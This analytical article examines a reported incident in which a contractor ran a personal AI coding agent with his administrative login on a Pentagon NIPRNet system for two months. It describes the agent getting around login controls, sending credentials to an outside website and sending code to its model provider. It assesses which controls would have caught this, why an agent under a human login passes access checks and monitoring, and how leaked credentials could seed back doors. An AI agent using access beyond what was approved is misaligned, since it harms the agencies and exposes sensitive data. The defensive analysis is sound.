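WIRED's sources said that Accenture did not at first report the breach to the government and that its staff did not treat it as serious or urgent.

WIRED wrote that contractors must report incidents within 72 hours of discovery, citing a Federal Register document from June 2026. That document is only a proposal. It would give civilian agencies' contractors duties that defence contractors have traditionally had, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* says the proposal includes a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents involving controlled unclassified information (CUI). Defence contracts already contain a separate 72-hour rule, so WIRED was probably right about the duty even though it cited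 the wrong document.

The existing rule may not have applied, because it is written mainly for contractors' own computer systems and this system apparently belonged to the government. A different reporting procedure may have governed it. Accenture has not said which obligations it had in mind. The 72 hours start only when somebody discovers an incident, so the two months in which the agent ran unnoticed would not count. A company that decides an event is not an incident may conclude that it has nothing to report.

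Matt Triner, who founded the IT consulting company Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that an incident like this would "absolutely" need reporting. He added that contractors often face penalties, including losing contracts, for disclosing incidents. Accenture has more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, including nearly $605 million with the defence department.

A separate case in October suggests that the risk is real. The FBI removed an Accenture contractor after blaming an intrusion on a failure to apply an available patch (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*). The intrusion may have exposed sensitive information about FBI employees. In that case, the FBI publicly explained what had gone wrong, so other agencies can check for the same mistake.

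### Why someone might bring their own agent

The contractor wanted to automate the work, but no other motive is known. A likely one is poor access to AI coding tools. The Pentagon had asked companies in February 2026 to offer such tools because its software developers lacked "standardized, enterprise-wide access" to tools that are common in business, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks AI-Enabled Coding Tools*. Contractors were also under pressure to deliver faster and more cheaply, Triner told WIRED.

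Official alternatives arrived slowly. ChatGPT joined the approved tools at the end of August, only after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A chatbot in a browser is also a poor substitute for an agent that can edit files and start servers, and a developer who uses such an agent at home will notice the difference every day.

### Analysis: which safeguards would have mattered

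If WIRED's account is correct in every detail, data left the network by two routes, one to the third-party website and one to Anthropic. Claude Code sends text to a model on Anthropic's servers, including the contents of files it reads and the results of commands it runs. Over two months, the agent would have sent Anthropic a good deal of the system's code and configuration. If Anthropic kept the sessions, it may have the best record of what the agent did.

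The leak to the website may also have happened without an attacker. NIST rates flaws in software, so the "website" was probably an online tool for developers. According to the Chinese account, the problem arose while the agent was connecting to outside tools. The agent may have passed on the credentials because the tool prompted for them, or because they were in a file it uploaded.

An egress allowlist, which lets a machine contact only approved addresses, would probably have been the most effective safeguard. Developers need a few outside services, such as libraries of software packages, but there would have been no reason to include Anthropic on the list for this coding environment. The agent could not have done anything without access to its model. The list would have to apply to the coding environment alone, because staff use NIPRNet for ordinary e-mail and web browsing. It could still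 have failed if the third-party tool was popular with developers, because somebody might have added the tool to the list.

Tying credentials to a hardware token would have limited the damage from the leak. The Pentagon gives its staff smart cards for this purpose. The server sends a random number, and once the user types a PIN, the card signs the number with a key that never leaves its chip, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. WIRED's source said that the agent got around the normal login controls, which suggests that the system also accepted something easier to copy, such as a cloud access key. If such a key leaked on the first day and worked until somebody revoked it, an outsider could have used it for about 60 days, whereas a credential that expired after ten minutes would have left almost no time.

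But the card would not have kept the agent out, because once the contractor has logged in, a program on the same computer can often use the open session. To prevent that, the system would have to require the card again before each sensitive action, such as starting a server, and the contractor would have to be at the desk to respond.

Giving the agent a separate identity is good practice, but it would have helped only if the contractor had asked for one. Somebody who connects a personal account to a government system is unlikely to register the agent first. The six agencies' advice to compare a list of approved agents with those running has a similar weakness, because an agent that uses a human login looks like a human. Separate identities would work better if getting one took minutes and the agent's account could do most of what a developer wants. The contractor would then have had less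 reason to share a login that could do everything.

Software allowlisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs, might have blocked Claude Code at the start. But developers are the hardest users to restrict this way, since their job is to write and run new programs. An agent can also run as a script in a programming language that the list has to allow. It is unclear where this agent ran. If it ran on the contractor's own laptop, controls on government workstations would not have applied.

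Monitoring of outgoing data had two months to detect the leak. An alarm based on volume would probably have missed it, because a few passwords and a network map can take up less space than a photograph. The traffic was probably encrypted, so a monitor that could not decrypt it would have recorded only its destination, size and timing. The destination was the better clue, because a coding agent contacts its model every few seconds while it works. Thousands of connections from a sensitive development system to an AI company's servers should be easy to spot without interpreting the data.

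Some of the strongest isolation designs would have made no difference. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would have hidden the system's memory from the cloud company's staff, but the agent had a valid login. A kernel like seL4 would have enforced the contractor's permissions, which included administrative access. Certified encryption would have protected the stolen passwords in transit but would not have stopped them from going to the wrong website. An egress test would have found only the internet connection that NIPRNet is supposed to have.

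### Approved access in unapproved hands

An agent that uses a person's login gets all the access that officials have approved for that person. It passes every access check because the name, credentials and permissions all match. The paperwork behind the system's authorization to operate (ATO) still lists the same users and roles. It does not list the agent within the boundary that the official approved, so the system remains formally approved even though an unapproved program is working inside it.

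The official who approved this access had accepted the risk of giving it to a person. The government can vet, train and remove a contractor. It had done no equivalent check on the agent, which could follow instructions in a web page, work through the night and send whatever it read to a company outside the network.

Even if the logistics officers' helicopter-parts agent had an ATO and a gateway covered by a mathematical proof, one impatient officer could give a personal agent the password to the orders database, and that personal agent would bypass the gateway completely.

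A shared login also makes the clean-up much harder, because the logs record the contractor and the agent under one name. If the account saved 20 code changes a day, investigators would have to treat all of the about 860 changes from two months of work as possibly the agent's. They could look for signs such as typing speed or work at three in the morning, but a person running ordinary scripts leaves similar traces.

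The Pentagon's instruction on software, in force since 8 September, forbids what the contractor reportedly did. Staff may put non-public code, configuration scripts or infrastructure details only into AI services that the department has approved and that run on its own systems. The department also requires that officials be able to audit approved tools, and that suppliers promise by contract not to train outside models on government data. A personal account gives the department neither protection, because the contract is between the contractor and Anthropic.

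The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve AI-written changes to critical security functions. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that developers also remain "fully accountable" for such code. But the approval rule depends on people disclosing their use of AI, because a reviewer cannot apply it to code that arrives under a colleague's name with no mention of AI. A less prominent provision is more useful here because it requires the department to link its software inventories to monitoring tools that can find unauthorised programs.

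### The same act without an internet connection

Claude Code could not have run on a network with no route to Anthropic's servers. But classified networks now have models of their own, and a contractor there could give a locally installed agent the same kind of login. The main differences would be these:

| What the agent does | On NIPRNet | On a network with no internet connection |
|---|---|---|
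| Sends text to its model | The text goes to an outside company | The text stays on the network |
| Uses the contractor's login | It has administrative access | It has the same access |
| Saves faulty or harmful code | The code enters the system | The code enters the system |
| Sends passwords to a website | The website's owner may keep them | The connection fails |
| Leaves passwords in a shared file | Other users can take them | Other users can take them |

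The lack of a connection would have stopped both leaks, but it would not have stopped the agent from deleting data, changing code or reading files that the contractor had no need to see. A leaked password would be useful only inside the network, though a disloyal colleague or another agent acting on injected instructions might still use it there.

The NIPRNet incident could also affect isolated networks indirectly. Some tools and code are tested on NIPRNet before they move to networks that handle secret or top-secret data, according to a WIRED report relayed by 凤凰网. An attacker with the leaked credentials could have logged in to the test environment and hidden a back door in a tool about to move to a classified network. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told WIRED that the government's automatic code checks look for accidental flaws and may not recognise a deliberate back door. AI also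 produces code much faster than people, which leaves reviewers less time for each change. WIRED found no evidence of such an attack.

A back door on an isolated network could not receive live commands or send files straight to its maker, but it could still destroy data on a chosen date or hide a secret in a report that a guard later passes down to an open network. Williams also pointed to the aggregation problem in CUI. One document might give the location of a dangerous material and another the weak points of the building that stores it. An administrator's login on a system shared by several intelligence agencies could give a thief both documents.
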